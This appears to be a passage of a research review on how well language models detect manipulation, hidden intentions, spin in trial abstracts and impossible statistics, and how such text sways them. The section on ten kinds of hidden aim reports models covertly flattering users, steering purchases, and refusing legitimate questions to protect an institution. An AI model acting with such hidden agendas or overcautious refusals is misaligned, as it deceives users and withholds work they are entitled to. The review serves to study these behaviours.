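The newer models rarely miss manipulation, but they also flag most of the harmless dialogues as manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged only 35% of them. The two teams worded their questions differently, so the increase may not mean that models have become more likely to flag harmless dialogues.

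Film characters talk more dramatically than most people, so Gao and colleagues built a second dataset from 5,000 unscripted conversations in web videos. On the test dialogues with unanimous labels, GPT-5 Chat answered 70.9% correctly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 70.3%.

The same model erred in the opposite direction on courtroom exchanges. Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) labeled 1,063 of these for *CLAIM*, some from the US Supreme Court and others from television shows such as *The People's Court*. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 Chat on this material, it flagged only about 5% of the harmless exchanges but missed 54% of the manipulative ones. Perhaps it classifies forceful argument by lawyers and litigants as normal in court where the annotators labeled it manipulative. GPT-5 Chat's threshold for manipulation differs from the annotators', and whether it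 flags too much or too little depends on the setting.

### Stating each speaker's intent first

If detecting manipulation depends on theory of mind, a model might do better after working out what each speaker wants. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, using GPT-4 on about 875 of the film dialogues. The model first summarized each character's intent, then reread the dialogue with the two summaries and judged whether it was manipulative.

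Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6% when the model was asked about intent. Missed cases fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Asking the model to reason step by step alone raised accuracy to 70.3%, so about half the gain did not depend on asking about intent.

Much of the rest of the improvement came from answering "yes" more often on a test where "yes" is usually right. If manipulative and harmless dialogues counted equally, the improvement would shrink from five percentage points to two (about 67% to 69%). Ma and colleagues argue that missed manipulation does more harm than a false alarm. That may be true for someone in an abusive relationship, and it is a reason to prefer a model that flags manipulation more readily, but it doesn't show that the model understands people better.

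In a check of 50 manipulative dialogues, GPT-4's summaries identified the right manipulator 82% of the time. That is respectable, given that two human annotators initially agreed on who the manipulator was in only 74% of them. The check left out harmless dialogues, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly attributes a sinister motive to an innocent speaker.

Later results are mixed. Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried an intent-first step with Mistral 7B, a small model, on the courtroom exchanges. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but giving the model five labeled examples worked equally well. The step helped more with identifying the manipulator, raising accuracy from 34% to 53%. The models still often attributed manipulative intent to the wrong person.

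In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, list what each contestant did, and then infer the attitudes behind it. Its accuracy at labeling manipulation techniques rose from 27% to 42%, though on only 220 dialogues.

Gao and colleagues retested the method of Ma and colleagues on three small models, and accuracy on the film dialogues fell for all three. Accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini dropped from 70% to 66%, but it wrongly flagged about 86 of the 180 harmless dialogues instead of 150, so it had become better at telling manipulative dialogues from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B got worse by any measure, catching 28% of the manipulative dialogues, down from 62%. Asking about intent seems to help some models a little, and it can make a model either more or less likely to flag a dialogue as manipulative.

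### Techniques and aims

Most of these tests treat labeling a technique and inferring an aim as the same task. A reader can often label a technique, such as flattery, a guilt trip or loaded language (words chosen for their emotional charge), from the wording alone. But to infer an aim, the reader has to form a view of what the speaker wants.

Suppose Tom mentions that he could not afford his flat without his flatmate Maya. An hour later, Maya tells him and their other flatmate, Priya, that she has a job interview in another city on Friday. "You've looked exhausted all week," Tom says. "Stay home and rest. There will be other jobs." Priya, who has nothing to gain, disagrees. "After all the evenings I spent helping you prepare?" she says. "If you don't go, I'll never forgive you."

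Someone labeling techniques would mark the guilt trip and the threat in Priya's reply and find only concern in Tom's. But Tom's reply would worry someone asking what each of them wants. He may sincerely think that Maya needs rest, but he also benefits if she stays, and his wording doesn't show which is his reason. Priya is pushing Maya toward something Maya already wants. Because Priya gets no benefit, she is not manipulating Maya by the definition that Wang and colleagues use, but she is according to the philosophical accounts that count pressure as enough.

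Models are also poor at labeling persuasion techniques. Most of the evidence comes from research on propaganda. In the usual test, a model marks each passage in a news article that uses a persuasion technique and names the technique. Researchers score the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked passages that are right with the share of real ones the model found. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports scores of 0.09 to 0.25 for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, depending on the instructions.

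Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) reported somewhat better results in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*. They labelled 3,922 passages in 1,266 articles about two political events in India, using a list of 20 propaganda techniques. Their best prompting method scored 0.36, and a fine-tuned model scored 0.41. On an older, widely used collection of news articles, no method scored above 0.24.

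These scores understate the models' ability, because a model loses credit for marking a slightly different stretch of text. Human annotators overlapped by only 0.63 in the Indian study, on 20 articles the researchers chose partly for their difficulty. Naming the technique is much easier when somebody else has already marked the passage. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) gives 0.62 as the best result on this task in a 2020 competition.

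*PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on classifying techniques and stating the author's intent in the same articles. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.07 and 0.27 at classifying techniques, but its one-sentence statements of intent scored 0.85 to 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers. That measure can give high scores to any two sentences on the same subject, and only one person wrote each human reference answer. Still, the result suggests that a model can get the gist of an article's purpose without being able to identify the passages that serve it.

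*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a stricter test. The researchers worked with professional fact-checkers to label 1,600 news articles. For each article that contained disinformation, annotators chose from five aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. When large models had to select all of an article's aims, they scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on a version of F1, while small fine-tuned models scored up to 0.82.

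The same researchers had five large models analyze an article's possible aims before deciding whether it was disinformation. Across five English collections, the average F1 for spotting disinformation rose from 0.72 to 0.78, and it rose more in each of six other languages. This is the best evidence that thinking about intent helps, but the instructions also warned that the text might hide malicious intent and described common disinformation campaigns. The labels also assume that credible articles have no malicious aim, so a model that finds such an aim has almost decided that the article is disinformation.

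### Disagreement about the labels

Human labels may not be reliable enough to grade a model. Annotators agreed more on the film dialogues than on most of the later sets. Kappa was 0.52 for the web videos and 0.43 for *Survivor*, whose annotators had particular trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. In the courtroom study, agreement was 0.68 on whether an exchange was manipulative, 0.59 on who was manipulating and 0.41 on the technique. For the news articles, the two annotators initially agreed on credibility 85% of the time and on aims only 65% of the time.

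Careless labeling by the students cannot explain the models' low scores. Suppose each film dialogue has a right answer and the students err independently of each other. If two students agree 83% of the time, each must be right about 91% of the time, and a majority of three about 97% of the time. A perfect model would then match the majority's labels about 97% of the time, far above GPT-5 Chat's 73%.

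Voting does not correct an error that all the annotators share, however, or help a model guess an unusual definition of manipulation. *MentalManip* lists "persuasion or seduction" as a manipulation technique. In one dialogue labeled manipulative, which Gao and colleagues reprint, a character urges Wolverine to join the mutants' struggle for survival and is open about his cause. Many philosophers would call that persuasion rather than manipulation, and a model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

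The success of small fine-tuned models suggests that such conventions matter a great deal. On the courtroom exchanges, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-5 Chat. The small model probably learned how these particular annotators assign labels, rather than gaining a better understanding of litigants.

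Keeping only the dialogues on which all annotators agreed makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. GPT-4 Turbo scored 66% on the unanimous film dialogues and 63% on the full set. Manipulation that three outsiders all recognize is the least covert kind, so the discarded dialogues may include the cases where a detector would be most useful. Reported accuracy can therefore be too low if a model loses points for defensible answers, or too high if the hardest cases are missing.

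Labels would be better if researchers knew the speaker's aim independently of the text. *Survivor* contestants, for example, often explain their schemes in private on-camera interviews. A researcher could use those interviews to decide who was manipulating whom, instead of asking students to guess.

### Ten kinds of hidden aim

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, avoided part of the labeling problem by building a set of texts whose aims they already knew. They studied AI models as manipulators, and used "hidden intentions" to mean covert agendas in a model's answers that can steer what users believe or do. These agendas can be unplanned. For example, a model might flatter users because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

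They defined ten categories of hidden intention and created about 400 question-and-answer pairs for each, half with the intention and half without. Other models then judged the answers. In one condition, the judge received a description of the category to look for. In the other, it had to decide whether the answer contained any hidden intention. The table gives the share of hidden intentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed.

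| Category | Aim | Missed when told the category | Missed when not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Avoid being held to a claim | 53% | Over 99% |
| Authority bias | Win compliance by claiming expertise | 6% | 4% |
| Safetyism | Protect an institution by refusing legitimate questions | 3% | 26% |
| Simulated consensus | Persuade by inventing agreement | 0% | 7% |
| Unsafe coding | Put speed and convenience before security | 3% | 58% |
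| Commercial manipulation | Steer purchases while seeming neutral | 51% | 14% |
| Political manipulation | Shift political attitudes | 4% | 4% |
| Selective personalization | Keep users engaged by agreeing with them | 45% | 41% |
| Emotional manipulation | Bypass judgment through fear, guilt or attachment | 6% | 10% |
| Disinformation and bias | Shape beliefs with false or slanted claims | 8% | 6% |

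The judge did best when the wording revealed the aim. Someone inventing a consensus has to use a phrase like "most people think", and someone posing as an expert has to claim a qualification, but deliberate vagueness looks much like honest uncertainty.

Oddly, GPT-5.4 missed far more commercial manipulation when told to look for it, and so did GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This is probably because an answer recommending one brand of car looks the same whether the model is promoting the brand or simply rates it highly. A judge told to look for covert promotion finds no proof of it, while a judge with vaguer instructions flags the answer as one-sided. The judges also saw only the answer, whereas the models in the YouTube test of paid praise had the information that the segment came from a sponsored video.

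Across all ten categories, most judges did worse without a description, but in different ways. o3 missed 52% of the hidden intentions, up from 22%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed only 2%, but it flagged 66% of the harmless answers, up from 15%. Giving the judge all ten descriptions at once recovered only part of the loss, and o3 still missed a third of the hidden intentions.

GPT-5.4 was no better overall than the older GPT-4.1. It raised fewer false alarms when it had no description, but missed more. The other judges all date from 2025, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

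Labels can be wrong even when the intended aim is known. Srivastav and colleagues concede that an answer free of one hidden intention may contain another, so a judge that correctly flags it loses a point. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked a tenth of the texts. Their kappa ranged from 0.47 for unsafe code to 0.97 for simulated consensus. On the other hand, the texts were easier to judge than real ones in some respects, since each contained a single exchange and expressed its hidden intention overtly.

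### When manipulative texts are rare

Half the texts in the hidden-intentions study were manipulative, as were about seven in ten of the film dialogues. The share is probably far lower in everyday use, so a text flagged as manipulative there would be less likely to be so.

Suppose 1% of texts are manipulative and a detector catches 90% of them, with false alarms on 5% of harmless texts. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless texts, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged texts, only 90 are manipulative, or about 15%. In general, where π is the share of texts that are manipulative:

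share of flags that are right = (catch rate × π) / (catch rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

The false-alarm rate matters most here because harmless texts outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a detector that caught every manipulative text would be right in only 17% of its flags. At the original catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be right, and to 0.1% for nine in ten to be right.

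None of the judges comes close. The table shows what the formula gives for their results when they had no description of the category, assuming that 1% of texts are manipulative.

| Judge | Manipulative texts missed | False alarms | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |

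Of the four judges, o3 missed the most cases and looked the worst on a balanced test, but its flags would be the most trustworthy.

While building their dataset, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 search film scripts for manipulative dialogues. They then checked 1,378 that it had flagged and found that only 464, about a third, were manipulative.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, will be hard to enforce with current methods. That seems right if enforcement means searching through mostly ordinary answers for manipulative ones. Enforcement is easier when someone already has grounds for suspicion. If people submit only messages that worry them, and 30% of those are manipulative, the detector in the worked example would be correct for 89% of the messages it flags.

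A regulator may also be able to tell that a model manipulates without identifying which texts are manipulative. Suppose an auditor runs that same detector on 10,000 answers from a model known not to manipulate and 10,000 from a model that manipulates in 1% of its answers. The detector would flag about 500 of the first set and 585 of the second, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The comparison requires a non-manipulative model that is otherwise similar, which may be hard to find. But it suits commercial promotion well, because a preference for one car brand across thousands of answers is much harder to explain innocently than a single recommendation.

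## Spin and impossible statistics in research evidence

Research reports are useful for comparing whether a model detects misleading text with whether it discounts that text, because they usually contain both the results and the author's account of them. An experimenter can change the account without changing the underlying finding, then measure how far a model's conclusion moves. Researchers have tried this with spin, which is wording that makes an unsuccessful medical trial sound successful, and with statistics that look impressively precise but cannot be true. Models could often identify the problem when asked about it, but the text still swayed them. The headline numbers make the severity of this failure seem clearer than it is.

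### Spin in abstracts of cancer trials

A clinical trial usually has a primary outcome, the main result its designers commit in advance to measuring. If the new treatment does no better than the alternative on that outcome, researchers can still make the abstract sound positive by emphasizing a secondary result or a subgroup of patients who did well, a practice known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from such trials.

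They tested 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 abstracts of cancer trials, each in two versions. An earlier team, led by Isabelle Boutron, had chosen abstracts that oversold a disappointing result and rewritten each one without the spin. The team kept the two versions' lengths within 25 words of each other and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". It also asked clinicians and cancer researchers to rate the trials, so the models' ratings can be compared with theirs.

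One of the trials compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The disease did not take significantly longer to progress in women on treatment A than in those on comparator B (P = .43, so chance would often produce a difference this large). The original abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the rewritten abstract concludes that it was "not more effective".

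Each of the 22 models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the version with spin, while the experts' ratings were 0.71 points higher. Every model showed a larger increase than the experts did.

The models were better at spotting spin than at resisting it. When Yun and colleagues defined spin and asked whether an abstract contained any, the models answered correctly 67% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while some weaker models gave the same answer for every abstract. Six models scored above 80%, but even these were generally more susceptible to spin than the experts.

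Spin also passed into the models' summaries. Yun and colleagues asked each model to explain the abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, GPT-4o Mini's 3.59 and OpenBioLLM 70B's 4.32. These gaps were close to those models' gaps on the original abstracts, and they hardly depended on which model had written the summary. Any faithful summary will relay an abstract's claims, so this doesn't prove that the spin misled the models that wrote the summaries. But the summaries give readers no hint that the trial failed, and they omit most of the figures that could reveal it. Nobody has checked how human readers would rate these summaries.

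### How much of the gap is a mistake

Some of the 3.38 points may be a reasonable response to different evidence, because Boutron's team changed which results were reported as well as the wording. In the breast cancer abstract, they removed a comparison of how long responding patients stayed well, which favored treatment A (a median of 19.0 months against 10.8), and added the death rates, which slightly favored comparator B. For a trial of a method for examining the cervix, the passage with spin reports a benefit among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the rewritten passage reports no significant difference across all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the first passage and 3 from the second.

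The phrase "not more effective" can also sway a model. Comparator B in the breast cancer trial was anastrozole, an established drug, so a treatment that works about as well may be quite useful to patients. A model that rated A poorly after reading the rewritten abstract could therefore be wrong. Since nobody knows the correct rating for each trial, the gap measures how much presentation changes a model's rating, but not which version misled it.

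Still, the experts read the same pairs of abstracts, and their ratings shifted about a fifth as much. They may have used the scale more cautiously, since a clinician who dislikes judging a drug from its abstract will probably give ratings near the middle. Measuring each gap against the usual spread of that reader's ratings would help show whether they did, though it seems unlikely to remove a difference this large.

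Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with GPT-4o writing the versions without spin. The average gap in ratings fell to 1.99 points, and accuracy at spotting spin fell to 60%. They suspect that GPT-4o removed spin less thoroughly than the human editors had. That would make the two versions more alike, so spin would be harder to spot and the ratings would be closer.

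### Asking models to look for spin first

If models can identify spin but don't use that knowledge, reminding them of it should help. Telling them whether each cancer abstract contained spin cut the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.94. Giving each model its own earlier verdict, whether or not it was correct, cut the gap to 2.59. Asking for the verdict and the rating in a single answer cut it the most, to 1.14, not far above the experts' 0.71.

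These prompts also told the models to treat an abstract with spin more skeptically, so the models did not discount it without being told to. The method also depends on how accurately the model detects spin. On the second set of abstracts, where the models' verdicts were often wrong, supplying those verdicts made no difference to the gap (2.00 points against 1.99), while supplying the correct verdicts cut it to 1.05.

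A smaller gap could also come from general skepticism, if a model marked down honest abstracts too. In the cervical trial, the combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the version without. The rating fell more for the version with spin, as it should, but this is only one example. The averages Yun and colleagues report are differences between the two versions, so they cannot show how far the ratings of honest abstracts fell.

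### An impossible figure in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley tested honest and flawed evidence separately, placing each among sources that disagreed. The model plays an assistant in a workplace group chat, where someone asks it for a single best estimate. In one of the three scenarios, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. A senior partner thinks 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, and a contact at another company says 80%. The firm's own analyst has studied 2,400 accounts and gets 49%.

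The analyst backs up the 49% in different ways. Sometimes she gives only the number, and sometimes she describes a sensible method as well. She may also add a 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how far chance could have thrown the estimate off. The valid interval runs from 46% to 52%, and the impossible one from 48.97% to 49.03%. A simple calculation shows why the second cannot be right. With 2,400 accounts, the margin on either side of the estimate should be about two percentage points:

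margin = 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.020

To get it down to 0.03 percentage points, the analyst would need more than ten million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model followed the analyst with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's figure − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources, here about 82. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure, here 49. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the impossible interval, writing that "something seems off", but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint is 53.5, so the index is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86, which means the estimate was 86% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure.

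Across six models and all three scenarios, a lone analyst who described a sensible method had far more influence than one who gave only a number. Valid statistics added to her influence, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much. But when she described a sophisticated method that didn't suit the question, she had hardly more influence than when she described no method.

Readers can sensibly give the analyst some weight for her method. A study of 2,400 accounts may well be better evidence than a partner's hunch, and an impossible interval doesn't mean she never studied the accounts, since she might have mistyped it. Pradhan and Goley therefore object only to the extra influence of the impossible statistics, which they think a rational reader should find no more convincing than no statistics. One could argue that such statistics should be less convincing than none, since someone who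 reports an impossible interval may have made other mistakes or invented the figures.

### Flaws the models could see

The other two scenarios contain less obvious flaws. In the marketing scenario, an analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an advertising experiment in 14 regions. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the advertising had no effect.) The test compares the actual result with the results from every possible division of the regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 such divisions, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public health scenario, an analyst estimates how common a disease is from sewage samples and clinical data, and reports a correlation of 0.97. According to Pradhan and Goley, noise in both kinds of data limits the correlation to about 0.75. The valid version of the scenario reports 0.71.

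To test detection, Pradhan and Goley showed each model one claim by itself, told the model that it was a statistical reviewer, and asked for any problems. All six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so they counted only the reviews that identified the specific flaw. By that measure, the models nearly always caught the impossible interval, and five of the six usually caught the correlation. None caught the p-value more than 23% of the time.

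The table shows these results alongside the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. The researchers measured each source's influence by switching its figure between high and low and recording how far the estimate moved. If all four sources counted equally, the analyst's share would be 25%. Each set of three numbers gives her share when she describes a sensible method with no statistics, with valid statistics and with impossible statistics.

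| Model | Interval caught | Share: none / valid / impossible | Correlation caught | Share: none / valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 72 / 60 | 96% | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 66 / 44 | 97% | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 62 / 46 | 20% | 61 / 69 / 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 48 / 43 | 84% | 51 / 62 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 33 / 44 / 40 | 93% | 55 / 63 / 65 |
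| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 35 / 65 / 51 | 75% | 74 / 90 / 95 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about as much influence when she reported an impossible interval as when she reported no statistics, which is what Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should do. With the other three models, the impossible interval increased her influence between half and two thirds as much as a valid interval would have.

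The public health scenario is much better evidence that models can detect a flaw in a claim without discounting the claim. The analyst had more influence on all six models with the impossible correlation than with the valid one, even though five of them could usually identify the flaw when they saw the claim alone. Readers can't tell from the message itself that 0.97 is too high; they have to remember how noisy sewage data are. To a reader who doesn't, 0.97 looks like the result of a better study than 0.71.

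In the marketing scenario, the impossible p-value also worked at least as well as the valid one. But the models rarely recognized the flaw under any conditions, so there were few cases in which they could have noticed it and ignored it.

The 74% figure averages over these three different situations. It covers only cases in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else, while the shares in the table cover every arrangement of the sources, so the two are not directly comparable. Pradhan and Goley found a similar pattern when they asked which source the model would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. In the investment scenario, Opus chose the lone analyst 94% of the time when she reported no statistics, 98% when they were valid and 52% when they were impossible. Sonnet did so 81%, 98% and 72% of the time. Both models therefore chose her less often when she reported an impossible interval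 than when she left it out.

### Doubts in the written reasoning

The models sometimes raised a doubt in their written reasoning and then did not act on it. In one trial, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but soon afterward called the analyst's estimate the "most methodologically rigorous". Qwen found the interval almost too precise, decided to assume it was correct, and adopted the analyst's number. A second AI model classified the reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4, whose reasoning OpenAI does not reveal.

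Such doubts were uncommon. The models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of investment trials, and the flaws in the other scenarios in at most about 6%. After questioning the interval, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The endorsement rate was 84% to 96% in marketing, and in public health it was 75% to 96% for four models and 32% for OLMo.

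Those rates are less damning when compared with how often the models endorsed the analyst overall. To check the classifier, one of the researchers labeled 100 randomly chosen trials, 92 of which the classifier had marked as endorsing the analyst. That sample mixes all kinds of presentation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doubting the interval lowered endorsement somewhat. The classifier and the researcher also agreed only moderately on which trials contained a doubt (kappa = 0.46). And a model that writes "I'd follow the analyst, but ask her to recheck that interval" would count as endorsing her, although many people would consider that good advice.

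### Better judgment or general skepticism

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the model's instructions. The first, a general request to think critically, had almost no effect. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the relevant checks, such as whether an interval's width suits the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed one. A real user would already have to know what kinds of flaw to expect to write this list, so it shows the most that instructions might achieve.

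The table gives the source preference index for a lone analyst, averaged over the three scenarios, first for impossible statistics and then for valid ones. The last two columns are calculated from the changes that Pradhan and Goley report.

| Model | No addition | Told to verify | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
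| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Telling the models to verify the statistics mostly made them more skeptical in general. Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and OLMo lost about as much trust in valid statistics as in impossible ones. Only Opus lost far more trust in the impossible ones.

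Pradhan and Goley draw the same conclusion about the checklist, arguing that every model that came to trust impossible statistics less also came to trust valid ones less. That is true of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, whose trust in impossible statistics fell a lot, though not of Haiku, which trusted impossible statistics very slightly less and valid ones more. But the checklist also widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. GPT-5.4's gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28 with almost no loss of trust in valid statistics, and Opus's grew from 0.01 to 0.22. The three smaller models came to trust valid statistics more. "Blanket skepticism", Pradhan and Goley's term, therefore describes these results poorly. The checklist improved the models' judgment, though it made two of them noticeably warier of valid statistics.

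The extra wariness may also have been justified. The analyst disagrees with three other sources, and the experiment doesn't show how much weight she deserves when her statistics are valid. An index of 0.72 could be too high and 0.42 about right. A test in which each scenario had a true answer could settle this, because a model that was too skeptical of honest analysts would make larger errors.

### Conflicts of interest in the same chat

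The group chat also contained a test of motivational vigilance, which Pradhan and Goley report only in an appendix. For every source except the senior one, half the trials included a remark hinting that the source had something to gain. For example, an advertising agency that reported good results had "pitched us on doubling the retainer" because of them. These remarks changed the index by an average of 0.018, while the analyst's method and statistics together changed it by 0.445, about 25 times as much.

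The models appeared to ignore the motives almost completely, but this could be an effect of averaging. A disclosure about the analyst should lower the index and one about her rivals should raise it, so the average could be close to zero even if the models responded to both. Some of the remarks also don't reveal a conflict of interest, such as when an analyst mentions that she presented the same model at a conference, which sounds more like a credential. This is therefore weaker evidence about motives than the tests with paid recommendations, where the speaker's reward was explicit.

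### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of the flaw in the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo, the two models they could inspect this way. They used probes, which test whether a model's internal activity differs between two kinds of text. They averaged the activity separately for messages with valid and impossible statistics, then drew a line from one average to the other. They could then score a new message by where its activity fell along that line. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that a random message of one kind scores higher than a random message of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds perfectly.

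To rule out probes that had simply learned the wording of one scenario, the researchers built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. Probes for whether the method suited the question scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, so both models seem to represent this suitability similarly across subjects. Probes for whether the statistics were valid scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in the group chat, which is close to guessing. These probes appeared to do much better when the model saw the claim alone, scoring 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that a signal of validity is present when the claim appears alone and disappears once several sources compete.

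The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The scores of 0.87 and 0.88 count a probe that was reliably wrong as a success. For example, a probe built on the public health scenario got every case in the other two scenarios backward, and this counted as perfect separation. Without that adjustment, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A probe that detected statistical validity in general should separate the cases in the same direction in every scenario. These probes may instead have detected the format of the numbers, because the impossible versions contain extra digits in the investment and marketing scenarios but not in public health.

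Some information about the flaw remained in the chat. A probe built and tested on the investment scenario separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, with an AUC of 0.995. The findings about method are more convincing. Those probes still worked when Pradhan and Goley controlled for message length and jargon density.

Tests of OLMo versions saved at different stages of training show that the model already gave impossible statistics nearly the same weight as valid ones after learning from example answers, before any training on human preferences. The difference in the index was 0.02 at that stage, 0.02 after preference training and 0.06 after later training on problems with checkable answers. So, at least in OLMo, preference training did not cause the failure.

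### Misleading with true statements

An impossible interval is an error visible in the text, but a writer can also mislead by selecting and arranging true statements. In a randomized experiment with news articles, *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts* found that a one-sided choice of facts influenced people's opinions as much as lies did.

False statements seem to mislead language models more than true but irrelevant ones, at least on factual questions. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions they could already answer. A true passage that didn't apply to the question led them to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for a false passage that did apply. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, accounts for much of the 29% figure. The true passage misled the other five models 16% to 26% of the time.

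*MisleadQA* also checks whether models disregard passages that they recognize as inapplicable. In a separate test, the models judged whether each passage applied to its question. When they had judged that a passage did not apply, five models were still misled by it in 7% to 19% of cases, and OLMo-2-13B was misled in 62%. Most of the models therefore usually acted on their own judgment.

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about Iran in English and Farsi, with hints that were true but written to be persuasive and misleading. The hints lowered the models' accuracy by 25% on average. When asked separately whether the hints were factually correct, the models often answered wrongly, yet they still used the hints in their answers to the questions.

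Models find it harder to resist a conclusion they have drawn themselves. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models sets of true posts about six news events. Each set suggested a rumor that none of the posts established. For instance, posts about a siege at a café in Sydney mentioned hostages at the windows and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. The acceptance rate stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts.

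Some of these inferences are better than others. One set of posts about a shooting in Ottawa mentions reports that the suspect had converted to Islam, so it is not reckless to believe that he had. Hu and colleagues also found that a warning could help without making models doubt everything. They built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim, and passed its assessment to the model. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points on a mixture of rumors and ordinary claims. A model that simply rejected more claims would have lost points on the ordinary ones.

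Models can also read evidence one-sidedly when the text contains both sides. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models evidence about a claim and four possible verdicts, one of which was that the evidence conflicted. On 150 claims where that was the correct verdict, four recent models picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, even though the instructions explained the conflict verdict in detail and gave three examples.

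Xu then asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided. The two models whose answers were reliable enough to use recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong, but reported one in fewer than 12% of the cases where they had been right to pick a side. The statistical-review prompt produced no such contrast because it made models criticize every claim, so Xu's result is firmer evidence that a model can recognize a problem and not act on it. One of the remedies Xu tried also produced false alarms, since it reduced the errors partly by making the model call one-sided evidence conflicting.

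The labels are less firm. No one has independently confirmed which of Xu's claims have conflicting evidence. One of them is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods, so a model that answers "refuted" is not badly wrong.

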